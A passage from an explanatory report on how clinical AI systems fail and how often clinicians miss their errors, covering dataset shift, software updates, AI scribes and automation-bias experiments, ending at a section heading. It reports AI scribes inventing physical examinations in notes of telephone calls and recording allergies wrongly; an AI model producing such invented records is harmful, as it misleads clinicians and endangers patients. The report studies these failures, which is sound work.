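Finlayson and colleagues' main example is the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital. COVID-19 changed the hospital's patients and the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model produced so many false alerts that the hospital's AI committee switched it off in April 2020. One of the paper's authors chaired that committee, but the paper does not record who first noticed the problem. Still, a large number of false alerts is the kind of failure that users report.

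The same model's failure to catch most sepsis cases was less visible than its excess of alerts. The hospital acted on the alerts within weeks of the pandemic's start, whereas researchers measured the missed cases at Michigan using records from almost 40,000 hospital stays, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

Finlayson and colleagues divide the work of recognising dataset shift between the hospital's AI committee and frontline clinicians. They ask clinicians to report causes of dataset shift, such as a new way of acquiring data, a new documentation template or patients unlike the service's usual ones. They also give clinicians the very different task of reporting its effects, by flagging models that "begin to systematically overpredict or underpredict risk".

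Individual staff can often see a cause of malfunction. A radiographer knows when the department has a new scanner, which can affect a model's performance greatly. One model for detecting hip fractures depended heavily on which scanner had taken the image, and performed much worse when researchers removed that information. Laboratory staff know when a new test for heart damage replaces an old one and gives positive results in more conditions. Ward staff know when a new set of standard orders changes the timing of blood draws. In one analysis, the time of the order was more useful to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests.

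Effects are much harder for one clinician to see, because an effect is a change in a rate and each clinician sees only a few cases. Finlayson and colleagues offer a checklist based on expert judgment, but they did not test whether clinicians can spot a model that has started to underestimate risk.

### When a software update changes the system's behaviour

Updates have caused both obvious and nearly invisible failures. After the upgrade in Boston, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. The programmers had meant only to tidy the code and expected no effect on the reminders.

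The nearly invisible case was a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its predictions suddenly got worse when the hospital switched its data management software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers traced the fault and corrected it by changing how they fed data to the model. A doctor looking at one patient would have seen a plausible risk score both before and after the switch.

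A more recent example comes from hospital reports to Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority. A new AI program on a monitoring device started to produce far more information than before. The notifications overwhelmed staff and reportedly delayed their response to an urgent finding. Staff could see that something had changed, but the extra notifications hid the urgent one.

Users of AI scribes may have no way to tell that an update has happened. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes, none of which gave a version number, so the researchers could only date the notes. A doctor who feels that the notes have got worse since last month cannot check whether the software has changed.

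### When a scribe invents or omits text

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings or scripts, so no real patient was involved. An AI model flagged possible errors, and two models from different developers then tried to refute each one. The remaining 618 findings were spread across 31.3% of the notes. A doctor on the team checked a sample of 21 findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician checked 12 and upheld them all.

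The kinds of error are more informative than the overall rate, because the rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of the notes, Fox and colleagues found that the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which might have prevented invented names and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

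Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had an examination section that described the patient's rash.

The clinician who made that call can see at once that the examination is false, but a dermatologist who reads the note a week later cannot, and would probably give the description more weight because it appears to be a colleague's observation. Whether an error is visible therefore depends on who is looking and when. The last good chance to catch many invented details is just before the clinician signs the note. After that, reuse of the note can compound even a small error (Klang, 2026).

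Some false entries look so ordinary that even the clinician may overlook them. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a scribe that, in simulated medication histories, recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies and replaced one drug in a combination tablet with another. The scribe got only 2% of the details wrong, so a clinician might stop checking.

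Omissions are even harder for staff to spot, because there is nothing on the page to question. Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4% of notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot with real patients in which 31 doctors rated 356 of the notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them. Fox and colleagues put the share with accidental omissions at 18%. The doctors were rating notes of their own consultations, so they could not count omissions of anything they had also forgotten.

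A test with a known script avoids this problem, because the tester knows what the note should contain. Ontario ran such tests on 20 scribes before recommending them to doctors in 2024. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's (2026) report on a critical review by the province's auditor general.

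Feedback from daily use gives a much patchier picture. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that doctors at a large American hospital system sent through a scribe's app. Over 50,123 consultations, the 470 doctors in the study sent 467 comments between them, but 415 sent none and one sent 151. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the comments related to safety. Another 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so often.

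These comments are good evidence that scribes make medication errors with real patients. They are almost no help in estimating how often this happens, because doctors who simply correct the note leave no comment.

### What one nurse can learn from six cases

A fall in accuracy is hard for one person to detect. Suppose a sepsis alert misses 20% of cases, and a fault doubles that to 40%. Suppose also that a nurse on one of the wards sees six patients with sepsis in three months. Six is a high figure, since the San Diego data suggest that a nurse there saw only about one correct alert in that time.

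The nurse's chance of seeing the alert miss three or more of the six rises from about 10% before the fault to 46% after it. So even with the miss rate doubled, the nurse is more likely than not to see two misses or fewer, which would be normal for an alert that is working properly.

Seeing three misses wouldn't prove there was a fault either. If one alert in 20 develops such a fault, a nurse who sees three or more misses should still put the chance of a fault at only about 20%. In a hospital with 40 such nurses, about four would see three or more misses by chance in a normal quarter.

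Now suppose that the hospital pools the cases of all 40 nurses, which makes 240. It would expect 48 misses before the fault and 96 after it. If misses are independent, the standard deviation before the fault, a measure of how much the number of misses varies by chance, is about 6.2. The rise is nearly eight standard deviations, far too large to be chance. The hospital can detect the fault because it has 40 times as many cases as a single nurse.

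Even the pooled count includes a miss only if someone finds the illness another way, for example when a nurse examines the patient, a blood culture grows bacteria, or the patient becomes obviously ill. If staff eventually recognise only half of the cases that the alert misses, the hospital would know of 24 misses among 216 cases (11%) before the fault and 48 among 192 (25%) afterwards.

The apparent miss rate still more than doubles, so a hospital that had always counted misses this way would see the change. But a hospital that compared the 25% with the 20% from the developer's original test might conclude that little had changed. As staff rely more on the alert to find sepsis, they will find fewer of its misses, so it will look more accurate.

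### Which failures to teach and which to count

Safety reports so far contain little about AI failures, so they don't yet provide the pooled data that hospitals need. Pennsylvania received more than 300,000 reports in 2024, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, an interview with the Patient Safety Authority's data director. Few of the state's reports involve AI, and those that do more often describe AI catching a problem, such as a fracture a radiologist had missed, than causing one.

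This is weak evidence that AI failures are rare. The Patient Safety Authority warns that staff may not know that a device uses AI, may not mention it in the report, or may follow a wrong recommendation and discover the error only much later. Staff are also more likely to be able to describe a success, because the AI system has just pointed it out to them. *From model failure to system harm* notes that there are no reliable figures for how often staff used the systems behind the available counts of AI incidents, so nobody can turn those counts into a failure rate.

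The table below sorts the malfunctions by whether they produce a sign that one person could learn to notice. It does not cover why clinicians so often miss visible errors.

| Malfunction | What one person might notice | Who found the documented cases | Teach individuals or pool data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System down | An old time on the latest score, or silence about a patient who should trigger an alarm | Automatic monitoring (imaging advice), a nurse (pagers) | Teach staff to check the time, and monitor alert counts |
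| Wrong or missing data | Advice that contradicts the chart, but nothing if alerts disappear | Users (aspirin), a researcher by chance (amiodarone) | Teach the contradictions, pool data for missing alerts |
| Unsuitable patients | A patient outside the group the system was built for | Developers (chest X-rays), users (chlamydia tests) | Teach who is unsuitable, pool data to measure accuracy |
| Single wrong answer | A conflict with the patient or the image, or a known trigger such as ink | Researchers (skin lesions) | Teach |
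| Less accurate overall | Usually nothing, occasionally a flood of false alerts | Researchers (Michigan's missed cases) | Pool data, and teach staff to report likely causes |
| Software update | Absurd or sudden extra output, or nothing at all | Users (Boston), researchers (intensive care) | Teach staff to report sudden changes, and compare pooled results before and after |
| Invented text in a note | A statement the clinician knows to be false | AI reviewers, with doctors checking a sample (telephone examinations) | Teach, for the person who signs |
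| Omitted text in a note | Nothing on the page, only a gap against memory | Testers with a known script (Ontario) | Teach a short list of items to check, and use scripted tests |

The arithmetic makes it nearly impossible for nurses to notice declining accuracy, so a nurse who is trained to watch for it and misses it is not at fault. The same training course could usefully teach the signs in the second column and ask staff to report every case of sepsis they found for which no alert fired. A single report proves very little, but the hospital needs all of them to count the missed cases.

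## How often clinicians miss AI errors

Clinicians miss many AI errors that contradict something they can plainly see. It is hard to say how many, and a hospital needs to know both how often clinicians catch errors and how often the same clinicians overrule correct output.

### Two rates and a worked example

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that staff overrule, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs they overrule. Appropriate reliance requires a high catch rate and a low wrongful override rate, but a training course can easily raise both.

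Suppose an AI system gives an output in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. Before training, staff catch 30% of the wrong outputs and overrule 1% of the correct ones. After training, they are more suspicious, and they catch 60% of the wrong outputs and overrule 4% of the correct ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 50 | 35 | 20 |
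| Correct outputs overruled, of 950 | 9.5 | 38 |
| Total errors | 44.5 | 58 |

The course doubled the catch rate and saved 15 errors, but it added about 28 new ones. Vigilance improved and care got worse.

The example assumes that all errors do equal harm. If following a wrong output did more than 1.9 times as much harm as overruling a correct one, the course would be worth having. The example also assumes that anyone who overrules a wrong output finds the right answer, which is optimistic.

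The balance between catching errors and wrongly overriding correct outputs depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so each percentage point added to the wrongful override rate cancels a 19-point gain in the catch rate. If the system were wrong half the time, each added point would cancel only a one-point gain. Many experiments include far more errors than a working system would produce, which makes suspicion look more useful than it would be on a ward.

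In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians reviewed 21 short invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, clinicians in the example above would catch 25 errors but introduce more than 150 by rejecting correct recommendations.

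It would be unfair to expect that on a real ward, though. The participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, so they could see it was wrong about half the time and had reason to be somewhat more suspicious. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which raises the combined rejection rate slightly, and they recruited through a paid online panel without checking licences. Perhaps the most useful result is that participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them.

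The same measure is useful outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. The adviser combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, although agreement didn't make it any more likely to be right. They accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice, so they became no better at telling the two apart. A study that counted only how often they accepted correct advice would have recorded an improvement.

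Even both rates can mislead if nobody knows what people would have done without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In a comparison group, the AI ran in the background and physicians could not see its output, yet they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Many of these cases evidently misled both physicians and the AI, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

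Few studies can show how often clinicians miss AI errors. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only 13 that reported results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice.

### Wrong suggestions and missed cancers in mammography

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, part of the standard system for describing breast images. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

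| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, despite averaging more than 15 years in the job (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*).

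The table compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column, so the wrong suggestions probably lowered the radiologists' performance by less than the full gap. The effect may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

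*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the software's mistakes would be common. It missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

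Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers made slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on these cases, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% is small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers they had found alone. An overall fixation rate doesn't show whether a reader ever looked at the tumour. Some readers may have looked straight at it and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

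The false alarms didn't mislead the readers in the same way. On those 14 cases, specificity (here, the share of healthy women not recalled) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it alone, but only two did with the AI. The software gave its marks low suspicion scores, 10% and 35%, which may have reassured readers.

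Both results could also have arisen if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports eye-tracking data that suggest this is not the full explanation, because viewing changed only on cases where the software was wrong. But all ten readers used the AI second, and they had little experience of working with it. Radiologists who had used the software for a year might trust it more, or might have learned what it tends to miss.

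### Nursing students and a red bar

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports one of the largest experiments. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each monitored ten patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely an emergency was, its notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

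Accurate AI estimates improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. These percentages measure changes in how closely the ratings of concern matched the patients' real condition, not the share of errors missed, so a figure above 100% doesn't mean that everyone was misled.

The AI's notes made very little difference, even when they did not support its estimate. The estimate appeared as a solid red bar, which "swept everything else away", said Mike Rayo, one of the researchers. This is worrying for the nurse with a sepsis alert, whose screen also shows a score beside evidence that might contradict it. However, the students had varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much years of ward experience would help.

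### What the 7% in pathology measures

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. This is a different kind of figure from the mammography results, so it does not by itself show that clinicians did better.

In one study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the AI was incorrect and the expert, who had been correct without it, was now incorrect too.

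Those 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of them, for example, the same 38 would be 27% of its errors. Reviews of older decision-support systems report rates of 6% to 11% for this kind of reversal, which could also understate the risk if they are percentages of all cases rather than of the systems' errors.

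In another 29 estimates, the AI was right and the expert moved to the correct side. So experts who switched sides to agree with the AI were wrong more often than right. A hospital that looked only at the average would have missed this, because the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI than without it.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists vary a great deal when they estimate tumour cells by eye, and one who repeats the task two weeks later will sometimes give an estimate on the other side of the cutoff by chance. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so the number of chance reversals is unknown.

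### A language model that cites its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most closely resembles how doctors now consult chatbots. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw the language model's answer with passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

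Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 correct ones, so the model helped them nearly five times as often as it hurt. (It was Llama-4 Scout, which was already weaker than GPT-5 on the researchers' own tests, and a better model would make fewer errors to begin with.)

The catch rate depends on the decisions in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. There were only 48 of these, and the physicians kept their correct answer in 31, or about 65%. The citations seem to have made a large difference:

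| | No citation seemed to support the model | At least one seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the correct answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the correct answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |

The physicians had good reason to rely on citations. When most of the physicians who checked a question thought that a citation supported the model's answer, the answer was correct 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. But relying on them misled the physicians on the few errors that came with a plausible source. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

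The causation could also be reversed, because the physicians judged the citations after seeing the model's answer. Those already partly persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more favourably. To find out, researchers would have to assign good and bad citations at random. They would also need one group that saw no citations and another that reconsidered without any help, since some people correct mistakes on a second look.

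### Physicians who improved on poor advice

Not every experiment shows people deferring to AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 critical-care physicians on up to six difficult sepsis cases. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

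The AI system did well on sepsis patients in general but badly on these cases. Physicians who always followed its single recommended treatment would have made the best choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for those without AI, although this difference could be due to chance.

They managed this mostly by adjusting the recommendation. When it was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away, such as slightly more fluid or a lower dose. These nearby treatments were much more likely to be the best choice than more distant ones. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians also chose exactly the treatment it recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without AI, and the increase was about as large for bad recommendations as for good ones.

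The two-rate measure treats every decision as either following or overruling the AI, but a physician who accepts a bad plan and halves the amount of fluid has partly followed and partly overruled it. For drug doses and treatment plans, it makes more sense to compare the quality of the final decision with and without the AI.

### Why the rates differ so much

An earlier pooled analysis, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by an average of 26% across very different experiments.

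| Experiment | Share of AI output that was wrong | Did people judge alone first? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | No | 55% to 80% of categories wrong after a wrong suggestion |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | Yes, six weeks before | 61% of AI-missed cancers also missed by readers, 29% without AI |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | No | 50% of wrong recommendations accepted |
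| Rosbach and colleagues | About half the images had substantial errors | Yes, two weeks before | 7% of all estimates reversed for the worse |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 14% in the pool of questions | Yes, immediately before | 35% of correct answers abandoned when the model was wrong |

A high share of staged errors can raise or lower the detection rate. Participants who learn when the AI was wrong, as they did in Choudhury's experiment, grow suspicious and catch more errors. They may keep trusting it if nobody tells them, especially after ten correct suggestions in a row.

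Difficulty matters because people rely on advice that they cannot easily check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. The cancers that software misses may also be hard to find, since the NHS readers missed 29% of them even without AI. But the sepsis cases were hard too, and those physicians did better than the advice they received, so people don't always defer to AI when a case is hard.

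#### Time pressure

Of these experiments, only the pathology one tested time pressure directly. The experts made half of their estimates against a 10-second countdown. There were 19 harmful reversals out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but in those cases the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it, compared with 19 without it.

A measure of reliance helps to explain this. It runs from 0, when people ignore the AI, to 1, when they adopt its figure. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, so hurried experts moved further towards the AI whether it was right or not. However, there were only nineteen cases in each group, and a countdown on a screen is not much like a backlog of slides at the end of a shift.

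#### Experience

Experience usually helps clinicians catch AI errors, but how much seems to depend on the kind of error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), and on some scans the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers rated them normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

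The NHS mammography readers were also very experienced, and they handled the false alarms well but missed the unmarked cancers. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, noted the same contrast in an editorial that Hall quotes. Expertise may help people dismiss a false mark because they can recognise that the marked area is harmless. When the software misses a tumour, nothing prompts them to use that expertise. This explanation fits the results of both studies, but nobody has tested it by showing both kinds of error to novices and experts in one experiment.

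The experience that protects clinicians from wrong advice may also lead them to reject more correct advice. Among the pathologists, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience (from under 5 years to over 15), but that measure covers good advice as well as bad. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also reports that experts and self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Without the wrongful override rate, which measures how often people reject correct advice, it is impossible to tell whether they judged the advice better or were just less willing to follow any of it.

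#### Judging first

People who answer before they see the AI's answer have something to compare it with. Participants in the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* judged each image before receiving any AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, and they kept about two thirds of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

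Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also make people more likely to stick with wrong answers. The same physicians rejected correct advice in 36% of the decisions where their first answer was wrong. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to answer before or after seeing the AI, so differences in tasks or participants could explain the apparent benefit of answering first.

### What staged errors cannot show about rare ones

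In the NHS readers' experiment, the software had missed a cancer in almost a quarter of the mammograms. Such misses are hundreds of times rarer in real screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review covering 447,676 examinations, gives a pooled proportion of false negatives of between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on how readily the software flags an examination. At those rates, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year would see between one and six cancers that the software had missed. An ordinary experiment cannot reproduce that rate, because each participant would have to read thousands of images to see a handful of errors.

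The rarity probably changes how people look, and they miss more when there is almost never anything to find. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe puts the share of women with cancer in North American screening at about 0.4% and notes that a disease's prevalence strongly affects how people search for it. People who know that an experiment contains many cancers go looking for them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading a set of mammograms with many cancers caught a much larger share of them than the original screening radiologists had, but also raised many more false alarms.

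If this argument is right, staged experiments make clinicians look better at catching AI errors than they are. Other differences from practice could make them look worse. Participants may take less care because no patient can be harmed, and they usually cannot ask a colleague, order another test or see the patient again the next day. A nurse who wrongly accepts a low sepsis score at noon may notice by two o'clock that the patient is confused, but accepting the score would count as a miss in an experiment with one decision per case. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and the answer may well vary between a screening clinic and a ward.

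Trials in real clinics can show the net effect of using AI. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many that the radiologists had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Any automation bias in that programme did not cancel the benefit. But the published results don't include a catch rate, so a hospital can't use them to work out whether the radiologists caught most of the software's misses or very few.

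### Who has taken part in the research

Most of the research concerns doctors making diagnoses. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with clinical AI. Of these, 88 covered diagnostic interpretation, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 documentation and administration, with some studies counted in more than one group. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients.

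Some experiments with wrong AI advice have been done outside radiology, dermatology and pathology. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Nurses have been studied much less than their role in answering alerts would justify. The evidence on them comes mainly from the Ohio State experiment, which included 12 licensed nurses, and from Choudhury's study of 59 nurses from an online panel, who judged diagnoses rather than the alerts that nurses usually answer.

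The research also has a gap on AI scribes, which is surprising because a doctor has to check every note that a scribe drafts. Nine of the 11 documentation studies asked staff about their experience of the tools, and only four compared the output with a known correct answer. Such a comparison can measure how often the software is wrong, but not how often the person who signs the note notices the error.

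None of these experiments tested how pharmacists, phlebotomists or laboratory scientists handle work prompted by an AI alert that a colleague received. Researchers would need a different measure for these staff, since a pharmacist who receives an antibiotic order has no AI output to accept or reject. The catch rate would be the share of orders prompted by wrong alerts that the pharmacist queries, and a wrongful override would be a delay to antibiotics for a patient who does have sepsis.

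## What laboratory studies show about training for automation failures

The experiments with staged AI errors measured how often clinicians miss them, but did not try to train clinicians to catch them. Psychologists in Berlin made the most direct comparison between telling people that an automated system can fail and letting them see it fail. They asked engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft. This task is very different from work on a hospital ward, but the researchers could control exactly which failures each student met before the test.

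### The AutoCAMS task

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within target ranges. Occasionally a valve leaks, a sensor breaks or another part fails. The operator must then work out which part has failed, send the matching repair order, and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the fault remains.

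An automated aid called AFIRA supports the operator. When it detects a fault, it turns on an alarm, names the cause and lists the steps to take. The researchers can make the alarm and the diagnosis fail separately. A missed alarm can lead to an omission error, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to a commission error.

Operators can check AFIRA's diagnoses against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds. Every check therefore leaves a click in the log, and the researchers can compare the clicks with a list of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis.

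Operators also have to record a reading every minute and click an icon that appears at unpredictable times. These tasks compete for their attention, much as a nurse's other patients do.

### A warning compared with two missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, they practised for an hour with AFIRA, a diagnostic aid, and encountered ten faults. The researchers told all the students that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it.

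AFIRA handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students and missed two for the other half. The students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter reviewed the record with them every 20 minutes, so anyone who had overlooked a fault that AFIRA missed found out.

The test followed on the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. AFIRA correctly handled the first nine, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

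| Failure in the test | Error | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | Did not notice the fault in time | 80% | 18.2% |
| Second missed alarm | Did not notice the fault in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Ordered the wrong repair | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm are consistent with 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. These groups are small, but a gap that large would be very unlikely if the practice had made no difference.

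The two groups also behaved differently before the faults. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when AFIRA was reporting no problem, students who had practised with missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for those who had received only the warning. The practice seems to have worked by making students check more often when nothing prompted them to.

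The warned group had caught up by the second missed alarm. This is an example of the first-failure effect, in which people cope much worse with the first failure of a reliable system than with later ones. The warned students had seen AFIRA handle 19 faults in a row, ten in practice and nine in the test, before it missed one. They learned about as much from that single miss as the other group had learned from two staged ones. In a hospital, the first real failure could harm a patient, which is the main argument for staging failures in training.

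Hospital staff may not even learn that a failure occurred. In AutoCAMS, an operator who neglects a fault can see the cabin conditions go far out of range. When a sepsis alert doesn't go off, the nurse may never hear that the patient, by then on another ward, turned out to have sepsis. If so, nurses would learn less from real failures than the students did, and feedback after a staged failure would matter more.

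The comparison may be unfair to warnings, though, because the students were told only that failures might occur. The experiment did not test a more specific notice, such as one that gave AFIRA's miss rate or showed what a fault without an alarm looks like on the gauges. Such a notice might have worked much better.

### Practice helped only with the failure that students had practised

The results for the wrong diagnosis are much less encouraging. By the time it appeared, every student had experienced two missed alarms during the test, and half had experienced two more in practice. Yet 17 of the 23 trusted the diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups.

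The logs help to explain why. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to AFIRA's diagnoses, so practice with missed alarms had not changed students' checking habits. Those habits did predict who would make the commission error. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

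The Berlin group had also tried the reverse (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2006 and 2008). Their students practised with an aid that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. Afterwards, these students checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but they did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues call the second finding exploratory, but it mirrors their own result.

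| Failure practised | Watching the system while the aid is silent | Checking the aid's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | Improved | No change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No clear change | Improved |

The students judged each function on its own record. This is partly good, because an operator who stopped trusting the whole aid after one fault would lose most of its benefit. But it also means that a course covering one kind of failure may leave people just as exposed to another. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include every automated function and the ways it can fail.

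If the pattern holds in hospitals, a simulated shift in which a septic patient gets no alert would make nurses check unflagged patients more carefully. It would do little to stop a doctor from giving antibiotics to a patient with lung disease because of a false sepsis alert. Users of an AI scribe would need separate practice with invented text and with omissions. A nurse who uses five AI tools, each with two functions, would need ten simulated failures, one for each function.

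It might be more than ten, because nobody knows how similar two failures must be for practice with one to help with the other. A broken laboratory link and a threshold set too high can both suppress a sepsis alert, but they leave different clues. The AutoCAMS experiments separate the alarm function from the diagnosis function, but they do not show how finely a course has to divide the failures within each.

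### One early mistake and the next one

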